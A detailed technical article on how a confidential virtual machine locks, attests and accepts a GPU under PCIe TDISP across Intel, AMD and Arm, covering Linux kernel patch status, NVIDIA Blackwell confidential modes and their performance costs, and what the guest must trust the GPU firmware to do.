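The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the guest and starts the guest. At first the guest can use the GPU only through shared memory. Williams explains that every assigned device starts this way, even if it supports TDISP.

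The guest's kernel checks whether the GPU has the PCIe capability bit for TDISP. If so, and if the guest has loaded a driver for its security manager, the kernel adds three files to the GPU's directory: `lock`, `accept` and `unlock`.

The guest reads the capability bit from PCIe configuration space, which the hypervisor can virtualise, so a hostile hypervisor could clear the bit. The three files would then be missing, and the GPU would look like an older model without TDISP. A guest that automatically fell back to shared memory might then expose its data to the host. A guest that requires TDISP should refuse the GPU if the files are missing.

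### Step 3: The guest has the interface locked

The guest detaches any driver from the GPU and writes the name of its security manager, for example `tsm0`, to `lock`. The request then passes through several layers of host software before it reaches the host security manager. On a typical Linux host, these layers include KVM (the kernel's hypervisor) and QEMU (the program that runs each virtual machine).

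The host then performs what Linux calls a "bind", which associates the GPU's interface with the guest's private memory and IOMMU resources. According to Williams (2025), in *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5*, a bound interface corresponds to CONFIG_LOCKED, so binding and locking are the same event. In Linux, the host is expected to wait until the guest needs the binding, which gives a driver time to configure the GPU through shared memory first.

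The hypervisor could bind a different GPU, or do nothing and reply that the lock succeeded. The guest would detect either trick in the next step, because a different GPU has different certificates and measurements, and the host security manager has no current report for the guest to check if nobody has locked the interface.

The host also needs protection, because it forwards requests from a customer's guest to privileged firmware. The kernel documentation divides these requests into reading information, changing the TDISP state, and reading or writing for debugging. A debugging request that changes the device requires a special privilege on the host, and the kernel permanently marks itself as modified afterwards.

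### Step 4: The guest collects the evidence

The guest obtains the GPU's certificates, measurements and interface report from the host, and confirms with the host security manager that nobody has altered them. On Intel's platform, the guest does this check with TDG.TDI.VALIDATE.

The report has to come from the current lock. In K.V's patches for Arm guests, locking the interface refreshes the host's stored copy of the report, so a guest that locks the GPU a second time doesn't read the old one. If the hypervisor kept the old copy and the settings had changed, the digest comparison would fail.

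### Step 5: The guest decides

A program in the guest, rather than the kernel, checks the evidence against a policy or sends it to a remote verifier and waits for the result. The GPU stays locked in the meantime and can't use DMA, so a slow verifier delays acceptance but doesn't expose anything.

If the hypervisor swaps in another configuration during the wait, the start nonce keeps the guest's approval from applying to the new configuration. The hypervisor can also block access to a remote verifier, which prevents a strict guest from using the GPU.

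### Step 6: The guest accepts the mappings

On Intel's platform, the hypervisor prepares two kinds of mapping, and both stay inactive until the guest accepts them through calls to the TDX module.

TDG.MMIO.ACCEPT covers the CPU's access to the GPU's registers. For each protected range in the interface report, the guest asks the module to accept the private mappings. This step compares the mappings with the report and exposes any pages the hypervisor swapped or left out.

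The guest calls TDG.DMAR.ACCEPT to give the GPU access to the guest's private memory. DMAR stands for DMA remapping, Intel's name for the IOMMU's translation of device addresses. The call activates the settings in the trusted IOMMU tables that connect the GPU's requests to that memory. The hypervisor could prepare similar settings for a second device that the guest has never checked, but they would stay inactive because the guest wouldn't make the call for that device.

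The guest needs both calls because a bad register mapping could send the guest's commands to the wrong place, and a bad DMA setting could let the wrong device access private memory.

AMD and Arm divide the work differently:

| | Intel | AMD | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | TDG.MMIO.ACCEPT | A request to validate MMIO | Validation of the ranges in the interface report |
| DMA | TDG.DMAR.ACCEPT, just before the start | A separate request to enable DMA | The guest's kernel enables DMA after attestation |

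In a discussion with Williams (2026), in *iommufd/vdevice*, an AMD developer points out that the requests that enable MMIO and DMA on AMD don't change the TDISP state. A GPU can therefore be in RUN while AMD's IOMMU still blocks its DMA. Williams lists MMIO validation among the commands that every platform needs, but says only AMD needs commands to enable and disable DMA.

### Step 7: The host security manager starts the interface

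The guest's request to start the interface takes the same route through the host. After confirming that the guest accepted the register mappings, the TDX module sends the start request to the GPU, which enters RUN.

The hypervisor can drop the request or falsely report that it succeeded. The guest can detect a false report with a state query. If the guest skipped the query, its driver would probably fail soon after, because a locked GPU rejects every access to its protected registers.

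### Step 8: The driver loads and the GPU makes its first trusted DMA

The guest's kernel now attaches the GPU's driver. An internal flag marks the GPU as accepted, so the kernel maps the GPU's protected registers as private and allocates the driver's buffers in private memory instead of using bounce buffers.

The first transfer is likely to be small, such as a list of setup commands. The driver writes the list to private memory, writes its address to a GPU register, and then writes to the GPU's doorbell register. The GPU accepts both register writes because they arrive as trusted packets. It then sends a DMA read with the T bit set. The processor's IOMMU finds the settings that the guest accepted in step 6 and confirms that the guest has opened the page to DMA. The commands then return over the encrypted link.

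By this stage the hypervisor can still interrupt the GPU, for instance by resetting it, but it can't read the transfer.

### The Linux controls

In Linux, the customer's software writes to the three files, and a driver for the platform's security manager translates each write into the calls for Intel, AMD or Arm. The table follows the guest patch that Williams posted in August 2025.

| File | What the guest writes | Result |
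|---|---|---|
| `lock` | The security manager's name | The interface moves to CONFIG_LOCKED |
| `accept` | 1 | The interface moves to RUN, and the IOMMU admits its trusted DMA |
| `unlock` | The name it gave to `lock` | The interface returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED |

A write to `accept` therefore has to carry out steps 6 and 7 together. Writing 0 to `accept` produces an error, because a running interface can't go back to the locked state. The guest has to use `unlock` to withdraw its acceptance.

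Reading `accept` returns the kernel's own flag, not the GPU's current state. The flag is 1 for an accepted GPU and stays at 1 if the GPU later enters ERROR, so monitoring software also needs to query the interface's state to detect the failure.

The patch treats all of a device's memory ranges as private once the guest accepts the device. That would be wrong for a GPU with an unprotected range, such as the performance counters in the earlier example. AMD's guest patches of February 2026 instead use the interface report to determine which ranges are private.

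#### Why a driver can't stay loaded

All three files return a "busy" error while a driver is attached to the GPU. The Linux kernel's *device core* patch, which adds the internal flag for accepted devices, calls acceptance "a violent operation" that invalidates existing MMIO and DMA mappings. Acceptance can change how the guest maps the device's registers, which physical addresses it uses and how the IOMMU translates the device's requests.

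The guest cannot accept a GPU while its driver is running. If it could, the driver would already have a shared mapping of the doorbell register. After the start, a write through this mapping would leave the processor as an ordinary packet, the GPU would reject it, and the driver would wait for a job that never began.

The driver's DMA buffers would also be a problem. Before acceptance, the kernel gives the driver the address of a bounce buffer in shared memory, and the driver may store that address in its own records and in the GPU's command queue. After acceptance, the IOMMU handles the GPU's requests under different rules, so the old address might fail or point to a different location. The kernel has no general way to find and correct every copy of the address. Detaching the driver forces it to discard its mappings, and restarting it creates new ones.

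Most drivers should need no changes. According to the device core patch, an ordinary driver should work the same way with or without TDISP because the kernel chooses the right mappings for it. The exception is a driver that must configure the GPU before the lock. It loads while the GPU is still shared, does the setup and detaches. After the guest has locked and accepted the GPU, the driver loads again and calls `device_cc_probe()` to check that the GPU has been accepted.

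The patch restricts the flag to the kernel's bus code, such as the PCI core, so an ordinary driver module can't declare its own device accepted. The change is sensitive because Linux has long trusted devices by default. Earlier related proposals, including a device filter and a flag for skipping bounce buffers, didn't get into the kernel. Williams nevertheless prefers a general mechanism to a PCI-specific one, because developers of platform firmware and embedded buses also want confidential guests to accept their devices.

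### Should user space or the driver start the GPU?

In June 2025, Williams and Alexey Kardashevskiy of AMD disagreed about which software in the guest should move the interface to RUN. An earlier draft let user space (programs outside the kernel) start the device before loading its driver. Kardashevskiy asked what would happen when the driver loaded. It would set two bits in the PCIe Command register, one that lets the device answer memory requests and one that lets it use DMA, and setting them would put the interface into ERROR.

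Williams answered that the driver should start the device itself. User space would check the evidence and mark the device as accepted, and the driver would check for that mark before moving the interface from CONFIG_LOCKED to RUN. Drivers would have to account for the lock having already handled the two bits. Williams said at the time that supporting drivers not written for TDISP was not a goal.

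The main reason for not letting user space start the device was safety, because the device could then stay active for an indefinite time with no driver. A GPU might begin sending interrupts as soon as it entered RUN, or one of its engines might need a reset. The driver can handle these events, while user space has little information about the device beyond its interface report. Linux normally enables a device only when its driver is ready, and Williams wanted to keep the same protection with TDISP.

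Kardashevskiy doubted that the gap was dangerous. AMD's platform can block the device's DMA until the guest is ready, the guest can avoid accessing the registers, and the operating system can ignore early interrupts. He asked whether Intel's TDX could also block DMA this way.

The August 2025 patch made user space responsible for accepting the GPU. Writing 1 to `accept` moves the interface to the RUN state, and the kernel rejects the write if a driver is already attached. The 2026 patches for AMD and Arm guests also require acceptance before a driver attaches. Supporting ordinary drivers, which Williams had ruled out in June, became the normal case.

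This seems a reasonable choice for GPUs, because customers can keep their existing driver and the program that checked the evidence still decides whether to accept the device. Kardashevskiy's answer about DMA is convincing on AMD, and Intel's example sequence has a similar safeguard because the guest opens its memory pages only after the start. But Williams's concern remains for a device that needs attention right after the start. A driver can call `device_cc_probe()` to find out whether the guest has accepted the device, but it can't delay the start until it is ready.

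The Command register problem also remained, and it became more pressing once unmodified drivers were supposed to work. In 2026, Kardashevskiy proposed having the PCI core avoid needless writes to that register, so that each driver doesn't have to handle the problem itself.

### Who sets the policy?

The kernel patches contain no rules about which GPUs to accept. Williams leaves that to a "relying party", meaning whoever depends on the result, and defers the software for making the decision to later work. In practice, whoever controls the program that writes to `accept` sets the policy.

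The guest's policy usually comes from the builder of its image, who can include the program and its rules in the image. If the launch measurement covers them, a remote key server can use it to determine which policy the guest will apply. The tenant (the cloud customer) may build the image, or may use someone else's and add rules after the guest starts, such as a minimum firmware version. The launch measurement doesn't cover these added rules, so a key server that has to check them needs separate evidence, such as an entry in the registers where TDX records events after launch.

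The policy is meant to protect the guest from the host, so the cloud provider shouldn't set it as the host's operator. But many tenants may start from an image that the provider built, and they then have to inspect the policy or trust the provider with it. The provider also chooses which GPUs and firmware releases to offer, so a tenant can refuse an old release but can't make the provider install a new one.

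The guest should wait for the remote verdict on the GPU's evidence before it writes to `accept`. The key server can withhold the model's key if the evidence is bad, but that protects the key only if the GPU hasn't already interfered with the guest. Once accepted, a GPU can write to private memory that the guest has opened to it. If that memory includes the guest's software, a malicious GPU could alter the program that will receive the key.

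Williams also let the guest's owner overrule the kernel. The June design would have let a driver ignore the "accepted" mark, for example during debugging. Williams considered this the owner's right, since Linux trusts its drivers and an owner who distrusts one can keep it from loading.

### What happens if the guest refuses?

A guest that refuses a GPU can still use it as an ordinary device through shared memory. The guest must first write to `unlock`, because a locked interface can't use even ordinary DMA, and then load the driver. The GPU stays outside the guest's trusted computing base and can't access private memory.

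This works well enough for a network card that carries encrypted traffic, but a GPU has to decrypt the data it receives. If the guest refused the GPU because of vulnerable firmware, sending data through an encrypted bounce buffer would still expose it to that firmware. The shared route is acceptable for work that isn't secret. It may also suit a GPU that passed NVIDIA's own attestation but failed a TDISP check for an unrelated reason, such as a register layout that the host couldn't map correctly.

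The guest has to enforce the refusal itself. Linux trusts devices by default, so the kernel may attach a driver to an unaccepted GPU as soon as it finds the GPU. An image for confidential work should keep the GPU's driver from loading automatically and load it only after the write to `accept` succeeds.

After a guest accepts a GPU, the two routes may no longer be interchangeable. K.V's patches for Arm prevent an accepted device from using the kernel's bounce buffers, because those buffers are shared with the host. AMD's patches remove the requirement that TDISP devices use them.

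### Upstream status in late 2026

The host's half of the work reached the main Linux kernel first. Williams, in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, describes a common framework that developers from several vendors had agreed on and one of three vendor implementations, which the Linux kernel's summary of the merge identifies as AMD's link encryption. For TDISP itself, Linux 6.19 gained only skeleton support for binding a device and forwarding the guest's requests.

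The guest's half has gone through several rounds of review:

- **August 2025.** Williams posted the `lock`, `accept` and `unlock` controls. A basic test exercised them on an emulated device, but it didn't cover binding or the forwarding of guest requests.
- **February 2026.** Kardashevskiy posted guest support for AMD. It was the second of four planned phases, and device attestation with certificates and measurements comes last. One of the test devices didn't use private MMIO for its main function, so the patches include a way to test private mappings from user space.
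- **March 2026.** Williams posted a revised version of the common framework.
- **April 2026.** K.V posted the fourth version of the Arm guest patches, built on that framework. They were still marked as a request for comments.

A guest with only the second of AMD's phases can lock a GPU, read its interface report and accept it, but the kernel doesn't yet supply the certificates and measurements that would identify the GPU or its firmware.

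The host interface that carries the guest's requests was also unsettled. In May 2026, Williams concluded that the categories in the kernel documentation had no security purpose after all, because the commands came from known specifications and the kernel could determine what they did. He leaned towards giving Intel, AMD and Arm separate request types instead of a shared set.

Intel was further behind in the main kernel. The 31 patches Xu posted in March 2026 covered only link encryption on the host. They were meant for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive", and reviewers were still asking questions about them in July. The Linux code that would make Intel's two accept calls depends on these patches.

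In Linux 7.2-rc5, released in the summer of 2026, the main kernel file for TDISP had not changed since November 2025 and contained none of the guest controls. The guest code was then available only as patches and in development branches, including those that AMD and Arm publish. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, announced a test version of 7.4 on November 8, so the guest code could have entered the kernel in 7.3 or 7.4.

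## What do NVIDIA's GPUs support today?

NVIDIA built TDISP support into its Blackwell GPUs, but its driver release notes of August 2025 and its deployment notes of 2026 don't list a mode that uses it. A customer who rents a confidential NVIDIA GPU should therefore expect it to use bounce buffers, unless the provider can show otherwise.

### Hopper and Blackwell modes

Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, can exchange data with a confidential guest only through bounce buffers. For Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP with link encryption as an alternative if the processor, firmware and driver also support it.

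The table shows the modes in their white paper. NVLink is NVIDIA's own high-speed connection between GPUs.

| Mode | GPUs per guest | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Bounce buffer | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Bounce buffer | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Bounce buffer, or TDISP with compatible parts | None |
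| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Bounce buffer, or TDISP with compatible parts | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe mode gives one guest all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The name is misleading because the mode doesn't use PCIe link encryption. It also doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, which NVIDIA says improves performance.

In all four modes, a guest receives whole GPUs. NVIDIA's (2025) operations guide lists Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU into several smaller ones, as unsupported in confidential mode. TDISP would let two guests each use a separate virtual function of the same GPU, as in earlier examples, but NVIDIA doesn't currently offer that.

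Some Blackwell products have no confidential mode. One is the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, according to an answer on NVIDIA's forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

Accounts of Blackwell's memory protection differ. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory encryption as one of Blackwell's improvements over the H100. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) say the GPU's memory is protected by access controls instead of encryption. NVIDIA's driver release notes (2025) mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips. Whether the memory is encrypted matters to a customer worried about physical attacks, and TDISP doesn't settle the question because link encryption ends at the GPU.

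### What NVIDIA has released

The August 2025 white paper is inconsistent about whether TDISP was available. It presents TDISP as a current option when describing the Blackwell modes, but later says that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs can use it "in the future".

NVIDIA's driver release notes from the same month make the second reading more likely. They cover single-GPU modes for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, and each mode's name includes "with a Bounce Buffer". They also list a limit of one Blackwell GPU per guest, although the white paper describes up to eight. On both points, the white paper evidently described support that the software did not yet have.

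NVIDIA has since delivered the multi-GPU mode. The *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested design for running confidential AI workloads, list single-GPU and multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and for the B300 in version 1.1.0. They don't list TDISP for either version.

Some of the servers in this design may already have the necessary hardware. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists Intel's Granite Rapids processors, which are part of the Xeon 6 family, and Intel has announced that Xeon 6 supports TDX Connect. In the same announcement, Intel said that it expected host operating systems to support TDX Connect later in 2025 and that NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell. A server that pairs Granite Rapids with a B200 therefore probably lacks only the software.

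Vendors can ship their own versions of that software before it reaches the main Linux kernel. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, for instance, listed a vendor's modified kernel as a requirement for Intel TDX. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is therefore a better place to look for a new mode than the main kernel. It lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode.

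### What clouds offer

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that, in September 2025, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in production, and no cloud offered the B100 in a confidential configuration. In June 2026, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed eleven providers that were adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius.

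That list isn't evidence of TDISP, since NVIDIA also uses the term "confidential computing" for the bounce-buffer modes. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft as planning to bring TDX Connect to future generations, but gives no date. An advertised "confidential GPU" may not have direct access to the guest's private memory, so a customer who needs TDISP should ask the provider whether it does.

### NVIDIA's benchmark

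In 2026, NVIDIA measured how much its confidential mode slows down a large language model. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, in a virtual machine on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. It ran the model with confidential mode off and then on, and kept everything else the same. The prompts were either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

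The table gives the change in throughput, measured in tokens per second per GPU, when confidential mode was on.

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| 8 | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| 16 | −5.3% | −2.8% |
| 32 | −6.3% | −1.0% |
| 64 | −6.2% | −2.3% |
| 128 | −7.5% | −3.5% |
| 256 | −4.6% | −3.6% |

NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance. The average loss in the table is 4.9% for the short prompts and 2.8% for the long ones, so 98% is better than the average for either prompt length. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, but those results aren't in the table.

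The benchmark post doesn't mention TDISP, and its test appears to have used bounce buffers. The test ran the same driver version, 595.71.05, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, in which Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid confirmed that a B200 server with TDX used bounce buffers. NVIDIA's post also describes a fix for copies that programs have to wait for in confidential mode, a known problem with bounce buffers.

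If so, the result shows that bounce buffers add little overhead on a well-tuned server, which weakens the performance argument for TDISP in ordinary inference.

### Where the slowdown comes from

Asad and Grunseid identified the transfer path by monitoring the guest's decryption software. They counted 17,505 decryption calls while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CPU. The average call handled about 517 KB, which matched the size of the driver's bounce buffer.

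They then compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same host, with the same disks and GPUs:

| Workload | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with software fixes | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

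The single-GPU rows come from different models, but Asad and Grunseid trace most of the gap between them to how serving software copies tokens back to the CPU. Normally, the software copies each new token while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that copy, which leaves the GPU idle. The fix moves the wait to a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

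Each submission of work to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the driver encrypts its commands. In one test, generating the next token for eight requests took about 185 submissions, which adds about 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8, so slower submissions account for nearly all of the increase. Combining many submissions into one, a technique NVIDIA calls CUDA graphs, removes most of the added time.

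Yin and Wang found larger throughput losses on a B300 than NVIDIA reported, about 13–14% for two ordinary models and 25–28% for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Software probably explains most of the difference. NVIDIA used a version of the SGLang serving software with fixes for confidential mode, while Yin and Wang started with the default settings of another program, vLLM. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages.

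Yin and Wang found that the GPU ran matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the speed at which one process could copy data to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second.

### Which workloads should gain from TDISP?

Apparently nobody has published a direct comparison of TDISP and bounce buffers on an NVIDIA GPU. Both studies of Blackwell treat TDISP as a future improvement. The overhead of the existing bounce-buffer path is the only basis for estimating TDISP's gains.

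If removing the bounce buffer returned copying to the ordinary speed that Yin and Wang measured, copies would be about five times as fast (55.5 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 4.9). This estimate is optimistic because link encryption adds some data to each packet.

The effect on the whole workload depends on *f*, the fraction of its running time that it spends waiting for those copies. The workload would run faster by a factor of

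*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/5).

A model that spends 2% of its time waiting runs about 1.6% faster (*S* ≈ 1.016), and one that spends half its time waiting runs about 67% faster (*S* ≈ 1.67).

Most inference is closer to the first case. The model's weights and the KV cache stay in GPU memory, and only prompts, commands and new tokens cross the link. TDISP should help more when a workload moves large amounts of data across the link.

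#### Loading models

A provider has to load the model's weights each time it starts a new guest or switches models. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B take up 59 GiB (about 63 GB). At the speeds above, the copy alone would take 5.6 seconds through a bounce buffer and 1.1 seconds with direct access.

The actual loading time can be much longer. In Yin and Wang's test, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds in confidential mode. A redesigned loader that still used bounce buffers took 8.4 seconds, so most of the delay came from how the default loader handled the data, and TDISP alone might not remove it.

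#### Moving the KV cache

Serving software can save GPU memory by moving part of the KV cache to the CPU's memory and bringing it back when a user continues a conversation. In one test of this, confidential mode raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The time fell to 413 milliseconds when Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which tries to overlap copies with other work.

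A server that keeps some of the model's weights in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU as needed has a similar problem. Asad and Grunseid advise against this setup in confidential mode because every copy uses the slow path.

#### Transfers between servers

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Large AI services use it to move data between servers, for example when one server processes the prompt and another generates the answer. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this feature, so the data has to go through the CPU and a bounce buffer.

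TDISP could make the feature available again, which might matter more than a faster copy. Asad and Grunseid expect the feature to work on a platform that supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. The guest would have to check and accept both. On the first version of Intel's TDX Connect, the data would still pass through the processor, making the connection less direct than on an ordinary server.

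#### Tuned and untuned software

The expected gains are smaller for software that already works around the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang reached 34.2 GB per second by using several processes at once. Direct access at 55.5 GB per second would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Direct access would still free the CPU from encrypting the data, which used about three quarters of a processor core at 10 GB per second in Asad and Grunseid's test.

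Software that hasn't been tuned for confidential mode could gain more from direct access. With vLLM's default asynchronous scheduling, Yin and Wang's model produced 3,550 tokens per second in confidential mode. Turning asynchronous scheduling off raised that to 4,104, although the default is faster on an ordinary GPU. If direct access let copies overlap with other work again, providers could probably return to the default settings.

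The extra 12 microseconds per submission is harder to predict. The encrypted link would protect the commands in transit, so NVIDIA's driver might no longer need to encrypt them itself. But NVIDIA could keep the driver's encryption for other reasons, and the delay would then remain.

### What TDISP doesn't cover in a multi-GPU server

TDISP protects PCIe connections, but in a server with eight GPUs, much of the traffic travels between the GPUs over NVLink instead. A guest using TDISP would accept each GPU separately, and each interface report would describe only that GPU, not its NVLink connections to the others.

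Blackwell protects NVLink connections with separate encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced bandwidth by roughly 10–18% and increased the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They attribute the entire 10–13% loss in training performance to NVLink encryption, so TDISP wouldn't reduce it.

Even with encryption, NVLink is far faster than the bounce-buffer path. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two B300 GPUs in one confidential guest, about 45 times the speed of a single process copying data from the CPU.

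#### Dividing a server among guests

NVIDIA's container design restricts multi-GPU assignment more than its hardware does. The release notes require every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and any multi-GPU guest to receive all of them. Yin and Wang instead divided a B300 server between two confidential guests with two GPUs each, and each guest saw only its own GPUs.

The server allowed fifteen groups: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. The host's Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for configuring the NVSwitches, activates a group before its guest starts.

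A guest can check its GPUs and see which ones are connected, but it can't verify the Fabric Manager program or the routing tables it sets up. If only the guest's own GPUs hold the NVLink keys, a hostile host that misdirected the traffic shouldn't be able to read it, though it could disrupt the job. Yin and Wang still consider the unverified Fabric Manager an additional dependence on the host, and suggest running it in a virtual machine that the guest can attest.

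The routing matters more in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode because NVLink traffic is unencrypted there. NVIDIA's attestation for that mode therefore covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

#### PCIe switches

Many servers also have PCIe switches between the processor and the GPUs. Unlike the NVSwitches, these carry the traffic that TDISP protects. An older switch that can't pass encrypted packets through would keep a server from using TDISP, even with a compatible processor and Blackwell GPUs.

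### Rubin and other accelerators

Rubin is NVIDIA's GPU generation after Blackwell. Its largest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 NVIDIA Vera processors in one rack. NVIDIA lists the system as available and says its confidential computing covers the whole rack.

The NVL72 may not need TDISP between its CPUs and GPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVLink connects them directly at 1.8 TB per second, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the system encrypts data travelling between them. NVIDIA could protect that connection with its own technology, as it does between Blackwell GPUs. TDISP could still be useful for network cards and drives attached over PCIe.

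The smaller DGX Rubin NVL8 is more likely to support TDISP because it uses Intel's Xeon 6 processors. Windows Report's *Intel Confirms Xeon 6 SoCs Powers NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Systems* mentions TDX and encrypted paths between the CPU and the GPUs, which could describe either TDX Connect or a bounce buffer.

Other companies' accelerators could use the same processor features. Intel's white paper *Confidential Computing* presents TDX Connect as a secure channel to PCIe accelerators from any vendor. TDX Connect covers only the processor's side, so each vendor still has to build a device security manager into its accelerator, supply certificates and reference manifests, and release a driver that works with an accepted device.

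## What must the guest trust the accelerator's firmware to do?

When a guest accepts any interface on a GPU, it adds the GPU's entire device security manager to its trusted computing base. Before then, according to Intel's device guide, the trusted computing base includes only the processor and the host security manager.

Each guest decides for itself whether to accept a virtual function on a GPU, and a guest that uses a different device doesn't depend on that GPU. But guests that accept functions on the same GPU depend on the same firmware, so a flaw that one guest can trigger may expose another.

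### The security manager's duties

The table lists the manager's main duties and how far someone outside the device can check them.

| Duty | What an outside test can show | What the guest must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Report the interface's state truthfully | Whether the GPU sends and accepts only the packets that the reported state allows | What the GPU does internally |
| Keep guests' data apart | Whether the GPU's requests carry an ID that belongs to the GPU | Whether each request carries the right guest's ID, and whether the GPU divides its memory correctly |
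| Protect keys and device memory | Almost nothing | Where the GPU stores keys, and which of its parts can read the memory |
| Detect configuration changes | Whether changes to standard PCIe registers cause an error | Whether the vendor has identified every other sensitive register |
| Erase a guest's data when the interface stops | Whether the next user finds leftovers in memory it can read | Whether copies remain elsewhere in the device |
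| Keep debug access from exposing data | Whether the measurements show that debugging is on | Whether there is an undocumented way in |

Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* can run such tests from the host for SPDM, IDE and TDISP. They can help find design mistakes, but malicious firmware could pass the tests and behave differently afterwards.

The processor's own checks are more reliable because they apply to every packet while the GPU is in use. For example, if the firmware reported a locked interface and sent DMA anyway, that DMA would still have to pass the IOMMU's checks. But the processor can check only what crosses the link, not how the GPU handles data internally.

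The requirements for device memory are also weaker than a customer might expect. Intel's guide requires the device to keep a guest's data in that memory confidential but makes integrity protection optional. A GPU that prevents an attacker from reading a model's weights could therefore meet the requirement even if it couldn't detect changes to them.

### Debug access

Engineers use debug interfaces to examine a chip's internal state, which on a GPU could include a guest's model or the link keys. TDISP permits debug features as long as they don't compromise the confidentiality or integrity of guest data.

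Intel also recommends that the device report an active debug mode or an attached debugger, for instance in its measurements. This is only a recommendation, so a guest shouldn't take missing debug information to mean that debugging is off. A strict policy would accept a GPU only if its evidence explicitly shows that debugging is off. After accepting the GPU, the guest must rely on it to stop trusted traffic if someone turns on a dangerous debug feature.

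### Keeping guests apart on one GPU

The host can prevent a GPU from impersonating another device, but it can't fully prevent the GPU from confusing its own guests. Suppose guests A and B each use a virtual function of the same GPU, with requester IDs 1 and 2. Both functions share one encrypted stream. A fault in the GPU could expose B's data as follows:

1. Guest A's program tells the GPU to read a certain memory address.
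2. The GPU sends the read with ID 2 instead of ID 1.
3. The processor's root port decrypts the request and checks that the ID is in the stream's permitted range. The range includes both functions, so the request passes.
4. The IOMMU looks up ID 2, uses guest B's translation tables and returns B's data.
5. The GPU gives the data to guest A.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted component misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The TDX module assigns each ID to only one guest, but that doesn't help if the GPU uses the wrong ID. Intel's architecture specification says that guests sharing a device rely on it to choose the right ID. Malicious firmware could choose the wrong one, but so could firmware with a bug in how it matches jobs to interfaces.

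NVIDIA's confidential modes currently avoid this problem by giving each guest whole GPUs. A guest still has to trust the GPU to erase its data before the next tenant arrives.

### Private and shared data in the same cache

The T bit shows that a packet came from a trusted execution environment, but not whether its target is private or shared memory. A running GPU can't use the bit to determine whether it has fetched a secret prompt from private memory or a public file from shared memory.

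This matters if the GPU caches data from the server's memory. Suppose all the GPU's functions share one cache, which identifies data only by its address:

1. The guest's interface reads a prompt from private memory, and the GPU keeps a copy in the cache.
2. The hypervisor uses another function of the same GPU to request data at the same address.
3. The GPU finds the copy in its cache and returns the prompt.

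The second request never crosses the PCIe link, so the IOMMU can't block it. Intel advises labelling each cache entry as private or shared, which would prevent this.

The device can't base that label on the T bit in the processor's reply, because a running interface has to ignore that bit. It would be safer to record which interface fetched the data and treat everything a running interface fetches as private. Some shared data would then get more protection than it needs, but no private data would be treated as shared.

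A similar problem can arise when a guest converts a private page to a shared one. The guest has to clear any secrets from the page first, but doing so may not clear copies in the GPU's cache. If the GPU later wrote an old copy back to memory, the host could read the secrets. The guest's driver should therefore make the GPU write back or discard such copies before the conversion.

### What could hostile firmware reach?

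An attacker who controls the firmware can read everything the GPU computes on, whether the data arrived through a bounce buffer or by direct access. The two designs differ mainly in what else the firmware can reach.

| Target | With bounce buffers | With TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompts, answers and KV cache on the GPU | Can read and change | Can read and change |
| The guest's shared memory | Can read and change | Can read and change |
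| The guest's private memory | The processor blocks access | Can access whatever the guest's DMA settings allow |
| The guest's operating system | Needs a bug in the guest's software | Can alter it directly if those settings allow writing to it |

The firmware can also pass stolen data to the host in either design. It could write the data to shared memory or put it in a configuration register that the host can read. Encrypting the link doesn't prevent this, because the firmware handles the data unencrypted.

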